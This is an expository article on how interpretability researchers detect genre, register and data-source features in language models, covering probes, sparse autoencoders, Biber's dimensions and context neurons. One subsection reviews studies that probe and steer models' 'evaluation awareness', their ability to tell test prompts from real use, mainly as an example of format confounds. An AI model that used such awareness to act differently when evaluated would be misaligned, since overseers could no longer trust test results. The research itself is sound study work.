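# Genre, register and data-source features in language models

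## How a language model's internal activity is read

Genre, register and data-source features are signals inside a language model that mark what kind of text the model is processing. Genre means a conventional type of text, such as a contract. Register is the pattern of language that goes with a situation, such as casual talk, and data source is the collection a training document came from, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. A patent and a forum thread about the same battery differ in most of their phrasing, which affects which word is likely to come next. Researchers have found single units and combinations of units inside models whose activity rises on one kind of text and stays low on others.

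Researchers have three main questions about these features. Do the features respond to the kind of text itself, or to something that tends to come with it, such as topic, language or punctuation? How consistently do they appear when researchers repeat the analysis or study another model? How do they affect the model's predictions, if at all?

### From tokens to predictions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or part of a word, given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33% and "your" 15%. To generate text, a program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give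 higher probability to the tokens that actually come next in a huge collection of text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe step by step. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, which the model passes through a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Every layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feedforward layer) transforms each token's vector separately. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if a model carries a signal for "contract" at an ordinary word like "the", attention must have brought it there from earlier in the document.

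Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all the layers exchange information through it. Leaving out normalisation steps, an MLP takes the stream $h$ and computes

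$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}a + b_{\text{out}}$$

where the $W$s and $b$s are learned parameters and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each entry of $a$ is one neuron. Its value on a given token is its activation, a word that researchers also use for the whole vector at a layer. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

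After the last layer the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{u_w}}{\sum_v e^{u_v}}$$

Ignoring normalisation, if a component adds a vector $d$ to the final stream, the logit of each token $w$ changes by the dot product of $d$ with that token's output vector. A single added vector can therefore shift the style of the output, for example by slightly raising the logits of many legal words and lowering those of many slang words.

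### Why the kind of text matters to a predictor

Suppose a predictor has some context but no label for the document it came from. If the possible kinds cover every case and do not overlap, probability theory gives

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \sum_{\text{kind}} p(\text{kind} \mid \text{context}) \cdot p(\text{next} \mid \text{context}, \text{kind})$$

The first factor is a guess about the kind of text, and the second is the prediction for each kind. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses the same formula, but labels the first factor as inferring a latent (an unobserved property of the text, such as its style) and the second as conditioning on it.

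Take a document that is equally likely to be a contract or a forum post. A phrase turns up that is ten times likelier in contracts. If its probability in a forum post is $q$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\text{contract} \mid \text{phrase}) = \frac{0.5 \times 10q}{0.5 \times 10q + 0.5 \times q} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Suppose "shall" has a 5% chance of coming next in a contract and a 0.1% chance in a forum post (both figures are invented). The mixture gives "shall" a probability of about 2.6% before the phrase and about 4.6% after it. A second phrase with the same ratio, independent of the first within each kind of text, would raise the probability of a contract to 99%. The predictor can then behave almost as if someone had told it the text was a contract.

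Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a formal account of in-context learning. They assumed that every training document comes from a hidden concept that governs how it unfolds, much as encyclopedia biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. They proved that an ideal predictor settles on the right concept as the number of examples in its prompt grows, provided that the concepts differ by more than the error introduced by the prompt's unnatural layout. Small models that they trained on synthetic data of this kind also learned from examples in their prompts, but only when the training data contained the hidden concepts.

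The formula constrains what a good predictor outputs, but a model could produce those outputs without storing the kind of text as one feature. It could spread its evidence for "contract" over thousands of neurons. It could also carry separate signals for legal vocabulary, numbered clauses and long sentences, none of which represents "contract" by itself, and still produce the same probabilities.

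In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) built the formula into models by hand for data source. They trained the models on eight collections, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, with a separate MLP for each collection in every layer. For text of unknown origin, they used Bayes' rule to weight the eight collections. The sources overlapped, with Reddit text weighted around 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news.

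In a simpler comparison from the same work, more directly relevant to ordinary models, Gururangan and colleagues put a token naming the source before each stretch of text and measured perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error (roughly, how many equally likely options would make the next token as hard to predict; lower is better). The label reduced perplexity from 19.9 to 19.2 in their smallest model and from 13.6 to 13.4 in the largest, but did not reduce it at the two sizes in between. We would expect this pattern if bigger models work out the source from the text itself, though perplexity alone cannot establish that they do.

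Labels closer to genre seem to help even less. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages, putting different labels in front of each page. Adding the page's web address lowered perplexity from early in training. Adding its topic and format, with 24 categories of each, made no noticeable difference. Perhaps the models inferred topic and format too quickly to need the label, or perhaps the categories were too coarse to help. The models did not ignore the labels, though, since their average score on nine benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 47.5 when Fan and colleagues supplied a fitting topic and format at test time.

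In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), scrambled web addresses worked as well as readable ones. This suggests that addresses help training by marking which documents belong together, and that their meaning may matter little. Fan and colleagues add that the groups a model infers from addresses may differ from the categories people use. So there is no strong reason to expect a model's internal divisions to match conventional genres.

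### Probes: testing for a known property

The most direct way to look for a known property is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run labelled texts through the model, record the activations $a$ at one layer, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$. A linear probe predicts "patent", say, whenever

$$w \cdot a + b > 0$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the probe measures how far each activation lies along it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used k-sparse probes, which can give non-zero weight to at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the probe uses only the single neuron that best tracks the property.

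Plain accuracy is a poor score for a rare kind of text. If 100 documents in 1,000 are patents, a probe that never predicts "patent" is right 90% of the time. Researchers instead count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) on texts that they held back from training:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

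Precision is the share of flagged documents that are patents, and recall is the share of patents that the probe flags. If a dataset contains 100 patents and the probe flags 120 documents, 90 of which are patents, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 82%.

Precision and recall are more informative separately than combined. Gurnee and colleagues point out that high recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as only French nouns when the label is "French".

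A probe's good score can mislead, because it depends on which examples the probe had to tell apart. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians that may have learned only to detect people if the other examples are random words. The same problem is common with genre, where a probe that separates patents from chat logs may have found technical vocabulary. Averaging activations over a whole document, a common shortcut, also hides whether a neuron fires throughout the text or only at certain words. And a probe detects information in the activations whether or not later layers use it. To test whether they do, researchers have to intervene, for example by setting the neuron to zero and checking how the predictions change.

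### From neurons to dictionaries

Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot interpret the model just by going through it neuron by neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly.

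A two-dimensional space has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three fit at angles of 120 degrees. A reading along one of the three then includes −0.5 times any activity along another. If the properties they represent seldom occur together, this interference seldom does harm, and the model can represent a third property with little error. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost perpendicular. A single neuron then responds slightly to many of them, so its activation alone is ambiguous.

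Elhage and colleagues note that if the whole residual stream were rotated, along with every matrix that connects to it, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect any single entry of the stream to have a meaning. Researchers have to look for meaningful directions instead, and without labels they do not know in advance which directions those are.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a method for finding them. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year, an encoder first computes an activation for each feature $i$ from the model's activation vector $x$:

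$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum over all $F$ features:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training minimises the average over many tokens of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\text{dec}}_i \rVert$$

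The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The second term includes the length of $W^{\text{dec}}_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty, without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder vector to match.

$W^{\text{dec}}_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. Researchers usually add this vector to the residual stream when they want to see how the feature affects the output.

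Two settings affect which features are learned. The dictionary size $F$ is the number of features available. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and a larger dictionary may break a broad feature into several narrower ones. The sparsity budget is the number of features that may be active at once, which $\lambda$ controls indirectly in the loss above. A common alternative called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations on each token (Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). In all three Claude dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

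The decomposition is approximate. Those dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Around 65% of the features in the largest one never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. The features also come without names. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, so "fires on legal contracts" is at first a hypothesis that needs testing.

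Researchers may not need the dictionary to detect a property they can specify beforehand. Peng and colleagues review a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did no better than classifiers built directly on the model's activations. They suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activations. They argue for using SAEs when nobody can say in advance which concepts to look for. Both situations arise with kinds of text. Researchers can probe for a known category such as patents, but if models group documents in ways that no existing list of genres anticipates, a probe will not find those groups.

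## Genre, register and data source told apart

A feature that is active on patents could be detecting patents as a type of document, formal technical prose, files from one patent database, or engineering vocabulary. A researcher who looks only at patents can't tell these four apart. Linguists have long distinguished the first (genre) from the second (register), and their definitions are a good place to start.

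### Genre, register and style

Biber and Conrad's *Register, Genre, and Style* treats the three terms in its title as different ways of looking at the same text. The register perspective looks at words and grammatical forms that are common throughout a text, and explains them by the situation where people use it. The genre perspective looks at the conventional structure of a complete text, such as the way a letter opens and closes. The style perspective also looks at common forms, but explains them by the taste of an author or a period.

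Register features occur throughout a text. In a sample conversation from the book, friends walking to a restaurant move from a PhD in Chicago to cinnamon candy to the lights on a tree, but they keep using "I", "you" and questions because they are talking to each other face to face. A genre marker may occur only once, often at the beginning or end. An excerpt can therefore be enough to identify a register, while genre analysis needs the complete text.

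We might expect a language model to represent genre and register differently. It could estimate register from the last few hundred tokens and update the estimate as the language changed. Genre might depend on one line at the top ("This Agreement is made between..."), and attention would have to carry that information through the whole document. If a feature stays active when a contract switches from legal phrasing to a plain list of addresses, it is more likely to track genre than register.

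Biber and Conrad make two other points that affect how to judge a feature. First, very few registers have words or constructions of their own. Conversation and news reports, for example, both use nouns and pronouns, but in different proportions. Second, registers have no single correct level of detail. Academic prose, medical research articles and the methods sections of those articles are all registers, so a broad "academic prose" feature and a narrow "methods section" feature could both be accurate.

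Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) note in *Register Always Matters* that language-technology researchers more often use "genre" where corpus linguists use "register", but treat the two as synonyms in their own paper. Below, the two words keep their separate meanings, whichever one a study uses.

### Biber's dimensions

In a 1988 book, Douglas Biber measured register variation by counting 67 lexical and grammatical features in texts from 23 spoken and written registers, then using factor analysis to find which features vary together. Factor analysis starts from the correlations between features across texts. If texts with many contractions also tend to have many second-person pronouns and few long words, one underlying factor can account for all three. Each feature has a positive or negative loading on each factor, which expresses how closely the feature follows that factor.

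Biber found six factors, which he called dimensions, and named each one after the function its features seemed to share. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum, as Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, describe it:

$$D(t) = \sum_{j} \lambda_j\, z_j(t)$$

Here $z_j(t)$ is the frequency of feature $j$ in text $t$, normally standardised against a reference corpus, and $\lambda_j$ is the feature's weight on that dimension.

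Dimension 1 contrasts "involved" with "informational" production. Features that load on the involved side include contractions, present-tense verbs, first- and second-person pronouns, hedges, verbs of thinking such as "believe", and clauses that drop "that". Those that load on the informational side include nouns, long words, prepositions, adjectives before nouns, and a varied vocabulary. For example, the invented sentence "I don't think it'll hold a charge, do you?" is involved, while "Repeated cycling of lithium cells causes a measurable loss of capacity", also invented, is informational, even though both are about batteries.

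Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, list the two poles of each dimension. The other five are:

| Dimension | Contrast | Features typical of the first pole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Narrative / non-narrative | Past tense, third-person pronouns |
| 3 | Explicit / situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses with "who" or "which", nouns such as "reduction" |
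| 4 | Open persuasion / neutral exposition | Infinitives, modals such as "will", "if" clauses |
| 5 | Abstract / non-abstract information | Passives, linking words such as "therefore" |
| 6 | Elaboration in real time / integrated information | "That" clauses after verbs, demonstratives such as "this" |

Dimension 1 seems fairly robust. In *Neurobiber*, Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extracted 96 Biber-style features from CORE, a corpus of web texts with register labels. One principal component separated discussion forums and question-and-answer pages from technical reports and encyclopedia articles, much as Dimension 1 would. Other components merged traits that Biber had kept apart. The dimensions also depend on which features the researcher counts. Graesser and co-authors applied Biber's method to the corpora he had used, but with 236 features, many of them about cohesion. They found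 six dimensions that differed from his, one of which contrasted consistent with varied topics. A language model may well divide registers differently.

These scores describe passages better than single tokens. Nieth and colleagues cut their texts to about 400 tokens, the shortest length at which they consider the counts stable. Scores also change within a document. When Milička and colleagues split human-written texts after the first 500 words, the later part scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1, meaning it was more informational.

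### Data source as a record of origin

A data source label applies equally to every token in a document, and nothing in the text has to reveal it.

Many studies of context features take their labels from The Pile, a public training corpus released in 2020. The texts under its 22 source labels differ in several ways at once. The patent label covers the background sections of US patents, so its texts share an origin, genre, register and technical subject matter. GitHub differs from most other sources in language (Python or C instead of English) and in layout. EuroParl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, contains many human languages. PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central are both biomedical, but PubMed Central contains full articles. The general web crawl contains nearly every genre. Each collection also went through its own extraction and cleaning, which can leave traces such as unusual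 line breaks. A probe that separates these labels has detected some of these differences, but we can't tell which ones from its score alone.

Linguists also use data source as a proxy for register. *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages* (2022) treats social media, web pages and Wikipedia as three registers. This choice is defensible because the paper defines register by the context of production, and tweets and encyclopedia articles do have different authors and purposes. But it allows one website to represent a whole register. In Nieth and colleagues' data, all the academic writing comes from the introductions of papers at one computational linguistics conference, and all the news comes from the BBC. A classifier trained on those texts could do well by learning the conference's vocabulary or the BBC's house style.

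### Taxonomies that keep topic separate

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a scheme that labels each web page with one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats. The formats include academic writing, legal notices, tutorials, product pages and comment sections. A research paper about law, for example, has a legal topic and the academic writing format.

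To check that the two sets of labels are distinct, Wettig and colleagues computed their normalised mutual information on a web corpus of 200 billion tokens:

$$\text{NMI}(T;F) = \frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

$I$ is the information that topic $T$ and format $F$ share, and $H$ is the entropy of each. The measure is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other. Its value was about 0.10. Some pairs tend to occur together, such as documentation and software development, but most topics occur in most formats.

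Wettig and colleagues also clustered the same pages using vectors from an embedding model. The clusters shared much more information with the topic labels (0.46) than with the format labels (0.13), and using 576 clusters instead of 24 hardly changed this. The result may not carry over to sparse autoencoders. Still, if a method without labels groups documents together, topic is the first explanation to rule out.

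Wettig and colleagues define "format" by style, intent and venue, which combines parts of register, genre and source. Their "knowledge article" has to come from a moderated platform such as Wikipedia or from a reputable publisher, so identical texts published in different places could have different formats. The classifier also takes the page's web address as input. Without the address, accuracy on pages with confident labels fell from 91.8% to 88.9% for formats and from 93.5% to 92.1% for topics.

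Web register classification is an older approach. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) describes the CORE corpus as containing nearly 50,000 texts in eight main registers, including narrative, opinion, how-to and interactive discussion. Annotators can give a document several labels if it has traits of several registers, and *Beyond the English Web* (2021) describes a separate class for texts on which they could not agree. Myntti and colleagues used a version with nine main registers and 25 subregisters. The ninth main register, machine translation, describes how a text was produced, so it has more to do with origin than with register. Myntti and colleagues also report that classifiers can recognise registers in languages absent from their training data, so at least part of what these labels capture is independent of language.

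### Hard cases

The definitions matter most for documents that combine genre, register and data source in unusual ways. In the cases below, a detector can be a neuron, a probe direction or a dictionary feature.

Suppose a forum post quotes two clauses of a contract and then asks what they mean. A detector for legal register should fire only on the clauses, while a detector for the forum as a source should fire throughout the post. Genre is harder to judge because what counts as a complete text is flexible. Biber and Conrad note that a joke within a sermon can count as a text of its own. So a contract detector should fire if the post reproduces a whole contract, from the names of the parties to the signatures, but two loose clauses are weak evidence of the genre. WebOrganizer would give the whole page one format, probably "comment section", and CORE would give it at most two registers. Because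 both schemes label whole pages, a detector that correctly fires only on the quoted clauses could look unreliable when compared with their labels.

When someone copies a Wikipedia article to a blog, the source changes but the genre, register and topic stay the same. Detectors for encyclopedia articles and informational prose should fire, and a Wikipedia source detector should not. But if the copy is exact and the blog adds nothing around it, a detector that works from the text can't distinguish it from the original, so it will fire and the researcher will count a false positive. Source detection relies on inference from clues in the text, so perfect accuracy may be impossible.

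Comments in program files can help show whether a feature responds to the data source or to the language of the text. On the comment "# no idea why this works, don't touch it" in a Python file from GitHub, a GitHub detector should stay active, as should a detector for program files as a genre. A Python syntax detector should become less active, while detectors for English and casual register should become more active. If a supposed GitHub detector turns off in every comment, it probably responds to code. A plain-English instruction file from GitHub would be a second test, because it contains almost no code.

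The casual email about patent law is the simplest of the four. Detectors for the topic of patents, the email genre and informal register should all fire. Detectors for patent documents and the patent collection should not, even though "claim", "prior art" and "invention" may appear in every sentence. Any neuron that researchers propose as a marker of patent filings, like the one in the next section, should pass this test.

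### Controls

The patent-law email is an example of a general control that holds the topic fixed and varies the genre. A researcher could collect patents, forum threads and encyclopedia articles about batteries. If a patent feature is active on all three, it responds to the topic. The reverse control holds the genre fixed and varies the topic, with patents on batteries, shoes and drugs. A feature that fires only on the battery patents is too narrow. A stricter version for probes is to train them on some topics and test them on others. Topic and format are nearly independent on the web, so most combinations should be possible to find.

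To separate genre from source, researchers also need texts of the same genre from several collections, such as contracts from court records and from company websites. They cannot make this comparison if each genre comes from a single collection.

If a probe's score collapses when markup is removed from the texts, the probe was relying on layout. Nieth and colleagues replaced all line breaks, indentation and repeated spaces with single spaces before they compared texts. Relying on layout is a serious problem for a claim about register, but less so for one about genre, because headings and numbered clauses are among the conventions that define a contract. It helps to report the scores from before and after cleaning.

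A bag-of-words baseline is a classifier that uses only word counts, not word order. If it matches the probe, the task needs nothing beyond vocabulary, and the probe's success is no evidence that the model represents anything more abstract. Classifiers based on counts can score very highly. In *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, Janicijevic (2026) used simple rules about word forms and grammatical relations to label sentences as introspective, causal, descriptive and so on. She then trained standard classifiers to recover the labels from weighted counts of 500 terms built from the same kind of information. The best one reached an average F1 of 0.948. As she points out, such classifiers learn to reproduce the rules. A probe trained on labels like these would probably score highly too, whatever the model represented about style.

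A fair baseline for register needs more than word counts. Biber's dimensions come largely from grammar, so a second classifier should use counts of grammatical features such as pronouns and passives. Even then, a tie with this baseline does not prove that the model lacks a register feature, because the model may compute register from these same counts. A stricter test compares uses of the same word, as a slang dataset discussed later does.

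### An example: probes for evaluation prompts

Research on whether language models can distinguish a test from real use illustrates how a label can be confounded with prompt format. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. The probe they chose reached an AUROC of 0.816 (the probability that it ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt, where guessing gives 0.5). Because prompt length alone gave 0.584 and the number of special characters 0.598, they concluded that the probe had found something meaningful. However, each of these baselines checks only one surface cue, and neither would capture a multiple-choice layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests were often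 more structured, and that it misclassified some real user requests that resembled benchmark maths questions.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the purpose and format of prompts separately, using the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and real chat prompts of matched length. She then had another model rewrite chat prompts as benchmark questions, and took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually worded evaluation prompts. She trained a second probe on all four groups. The table gives the share of each group that each probe classified as evaluation.

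| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue benchmark, casual wording | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe tracked format almost perfectly but did not track register. When Devbunova had chat prompts rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classed about 0% of them as evaluation. It was detecting layout, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for something more interesting.

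She takes the second probe's success as a sign that the model encodes purpose when format no longer reveals the answer. But all the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, came from one collection of chat logs, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so a probe that detected the content of those logs would produce the same figures. Her experiment also does not directly overturn Nguyen and colleagues' result, because they trained their probe on simple contrasting statements about being in a test and used a larger model.

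Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, removed format from the training data differently. They built their probe from 16 pairs of short prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator. On six models, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. The test set still compared real user conversations from one collection with benchmark items from another, so that score could reflect the text's source as well as its purpose. Their steering result is harder to explain by format. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of four of the models made them more likely to mention being evaluated, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This effect may still partly reflect the training pairs, half of which contain the word "evaluator".

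## Neurons and probe directions that mark a document's source

In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues searched small language models for single neurons that track a property of a whole text, such as its language or the collection it came from. They called these properties context features and the neurons that respond to them context neurons. Their largest model was less than a tenth the size of the best models at the time. Researchers were still using their method in 2026, and the problems they ran into persist.

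### Searching for context neurons

The study uses seven Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All were trained on The Pile for the same number of steps, with the data in the same order, so they differ mainly in size. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons and the largest has 524,288.

Gurnee and colleagues probed for 100 or more properties, 27 of which describe a whole text. Nine are human languages, with examples from the European Parliament. Another nine are programming languages, which a code-recognition program identified in files from GitHub. The other nine are sources in The Pile: GitHub, Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, Hacker News, PubMed Abstracts, research preprints, court opinions, emails from the company Enron, and US patents. For each property, the probe had to separate texts with that label from texts with the other eight labels in its group.

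The examples were random stretches of up to 512 tokens, which often left out the start of the document. This removed giveaways such as the name of a speaker's country, but also the headings and stock opening phrases that identify many genres. The nine source labels therefore test for source, mixed with register and topic, more than for genre.

A neuron has an activation on every token, while the probe needs one number per neuron for each text. Gurnee and colleagues used the average. For neuron $j$ and a text of $T$ tokens, that is

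$$\bar{a}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_{j,t}$$

They scored each neuron by the mean of $\bar{a}_j$ over texts with the label minus its mean over the other texts, and kept the 1,024 highest-scoring neurons in each layer. To get a probe that uses only a few neurons, they first fitted a probe to all 1,024, then repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and refitted it until one neuron was left. For small probes, they also ran a slower algorithm that can prove, given enough time, that it has found the best set of neurons.

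Mean difference, the simple score, was good enough for finding single neurons. Averaged over all models and properties, its top neuron reached an F1 of 0.832, compared with 0.831 for the slow algorithm's choice. A random neuron reached 0.573, and eight random neurons together reached 0.755. This suggests that many neurons in a layer carry some information about these properties, so finding one good neuron does not show that the information is only there.

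Averaging a neuron's activations over a text hides which tokens it responds to. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 4 on French nouns and 0 on everything else. If a quarter of the tokens in French passages are nouns, its average is 1 on French passages and 0 on English ones. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every French token and 0 on everything else has the same averages, so the probe can't distinguish the two. Likewise, a neuron that responds only to references to figures could be mistaken for one that responds to patent text in general.

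### What the neurons respond to

Gurnee and colleagues had a reason to expect dedicated neurons for context features, such as whether a text is in French. Superposition, in which features share neurons, suits two-word phrases such as "social security", because only one of them can end at any given token. A feature for French text is active throughout a French document, alongside the features for the phrases in it, so sharing a neuron with them would often blur the signal. The researchers found apparently dedicated context neurons, mostly in the middle layers.

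The researchers' three main examples are neurons for French, the programming language Go and US patents. To avoid the problem with averages, they recorded each neuron's activation on every token, inside and outside the context it responds to. Within that context, the neurons were active on many kinds of token, so the French neuron, for example, does not respond only to nouns.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of the 1-billion-parameter model is active on it only in Go code, so the neuron is not a simple vocabulary detector. They suggest that context neurons help the model disambiguate words like this one. What follows "return" depends on the language. Go functions, for example, often return a result together with an error value, which is rare in Java.

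The same check is less conclusive for patents. It can show that a neuron's activation on a word depends on the surrounding text, but not which property of that text matters. The eight other sources probably contain little prose about how devices work, whereas the Pile's general web crawl, which the test left out, should contain much more, in product manuals and engineering reports. A neuron for technical descriptions of devices could therefore look like a patent neuron in this comparison. Gurnee and colleagues did not test hard cases such as a casual email about patent law, so "patent neuron" is the best of the test's nine labels but may not be the most accurate description.

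The language labels have a milder version of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues note that the parliamentary texts are all similar in style and topic. The shared style can't explain how a neuron distinguishes French from Swedish, but a neuron could still respond only to parliamentary French. The French neuron also fires on French names in non-French text, which is some evidence that it isn't that specific.

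Many of the code neurons do not fire inside comments. By the test in the previous section, they respond to code itself and not to GitHub as a source. The probes were also least accurate on HTML and XML, which can contain a lot of plain text.

One neuron separated tokens in research paper titles from other tokens with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings. A neuron like this can still score high if the test includes few heading tokens. Suppose that a million tokens include 1,000 in titles and 2,000 in section headings (invented figures), and that the neuron fires on all of these and nothing else. A comparison of the title tokens with 3,000 random others would include only about six heading tokens, so the neuron's precision would appear to be 99%, although it is 33% over the full million tokens.

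Gurnee and colleagues think each context neuron responds to only one thing, but note that proving this for a French neuron would require defining "French" exactly and then searching billions of tokens for exceptions. A rare second trigger would not show up in a random sample, so to test a patent neuron, researchers would have to look at its strongest activations in text where they do not expect patents.

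### What the ablations measure

To test whether the models use these neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed one neuron at zero on every token and measured the change in loss. Loss is the quantity that training minimises, the average negative log-probability of the tokens that actually come next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is the loss, so if the loss started at 3 in the small model and 2 in the large one (again invented values), perplexity would rise by about 27% in the first and 0.4% in the second.

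Other kinds of text were nearly unaffected. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a context neuron is already close to zero outside its context, so fixing it at zero there changes little.

The drop does not clearly show that context neurons matter less in larger models, because the neurons compared may detect different kinds of context. Gurnee and colleagues do not name the text behind the 0.2% figure, but their other examples of language neurons come from the smallest model and their examples of source neurons come from the largest. Failing to detect French should hurt predictions more than failing to detect a patent, since a model that mistakes the language may predict words from the wrong one.

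Even if both figures are for French, the drop does not show that the feature matters less. The large model has 43 times as many neurons as the small one, and removing one neuron has an effect 40 times smaller. We would expect roughly this result if the large model divided the same work among more neurons, though the close match may well be a coincidence. Other neurons could also carry the same signal, so that the model can still use it after one is removed. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ablate whole groups of neurons that track the same property.

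A follow-up study shows that a neuron can detect a context well without the model depending on it. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, followed a German neuron through the training of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Its F1 for telling German from English had already reached 0.9 by the 13th of the saved checkpoints. At checkpoint 20, ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, the same ablation raised the loss by more than 10%, although the neuron's F1 had stopped improving at 0.97 around checkpoint 30. (They fixed the neuron at its average on English text instead of at zero.)

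Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that separated German from English with an F1 above 0.85 at some point in training. Most stopped doing so soon afterwards. For most of them, removing the neuron on its own had no noticeable effect on the loss, although all 229 would count as German neurons by their probe scores alone.

The one important neuron directly raises the logits of common German words through the residual stream. It also affects predictions indirectly through later layers, where some neurons continue common German three-token sequences only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues measured the two effects separately by ablating the neuron while holding later layers at their normal activations, and then doing the reverse. Ablation more than doubled the loss on German sequences that they had picked for their dependence on the neuron.

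All of this concerns language, and it is unknown whether a patent neuron has the same two roles. It could plausibly make words such as "embodiment" more likely directly and also activate later neurons for stock patent phrases.

The evidence for redundancy is clearer for another kind of origin, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (Blicharz and Grunwald, 2026) applies sparse probing to BERT, a language model from 2018. Its "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, not MLP neurons like those above. The dataset has equal numbers of human and machine texts in each of six domains, including news, books and Reddit posts, so a probe cannot succeed by recognising the domain.

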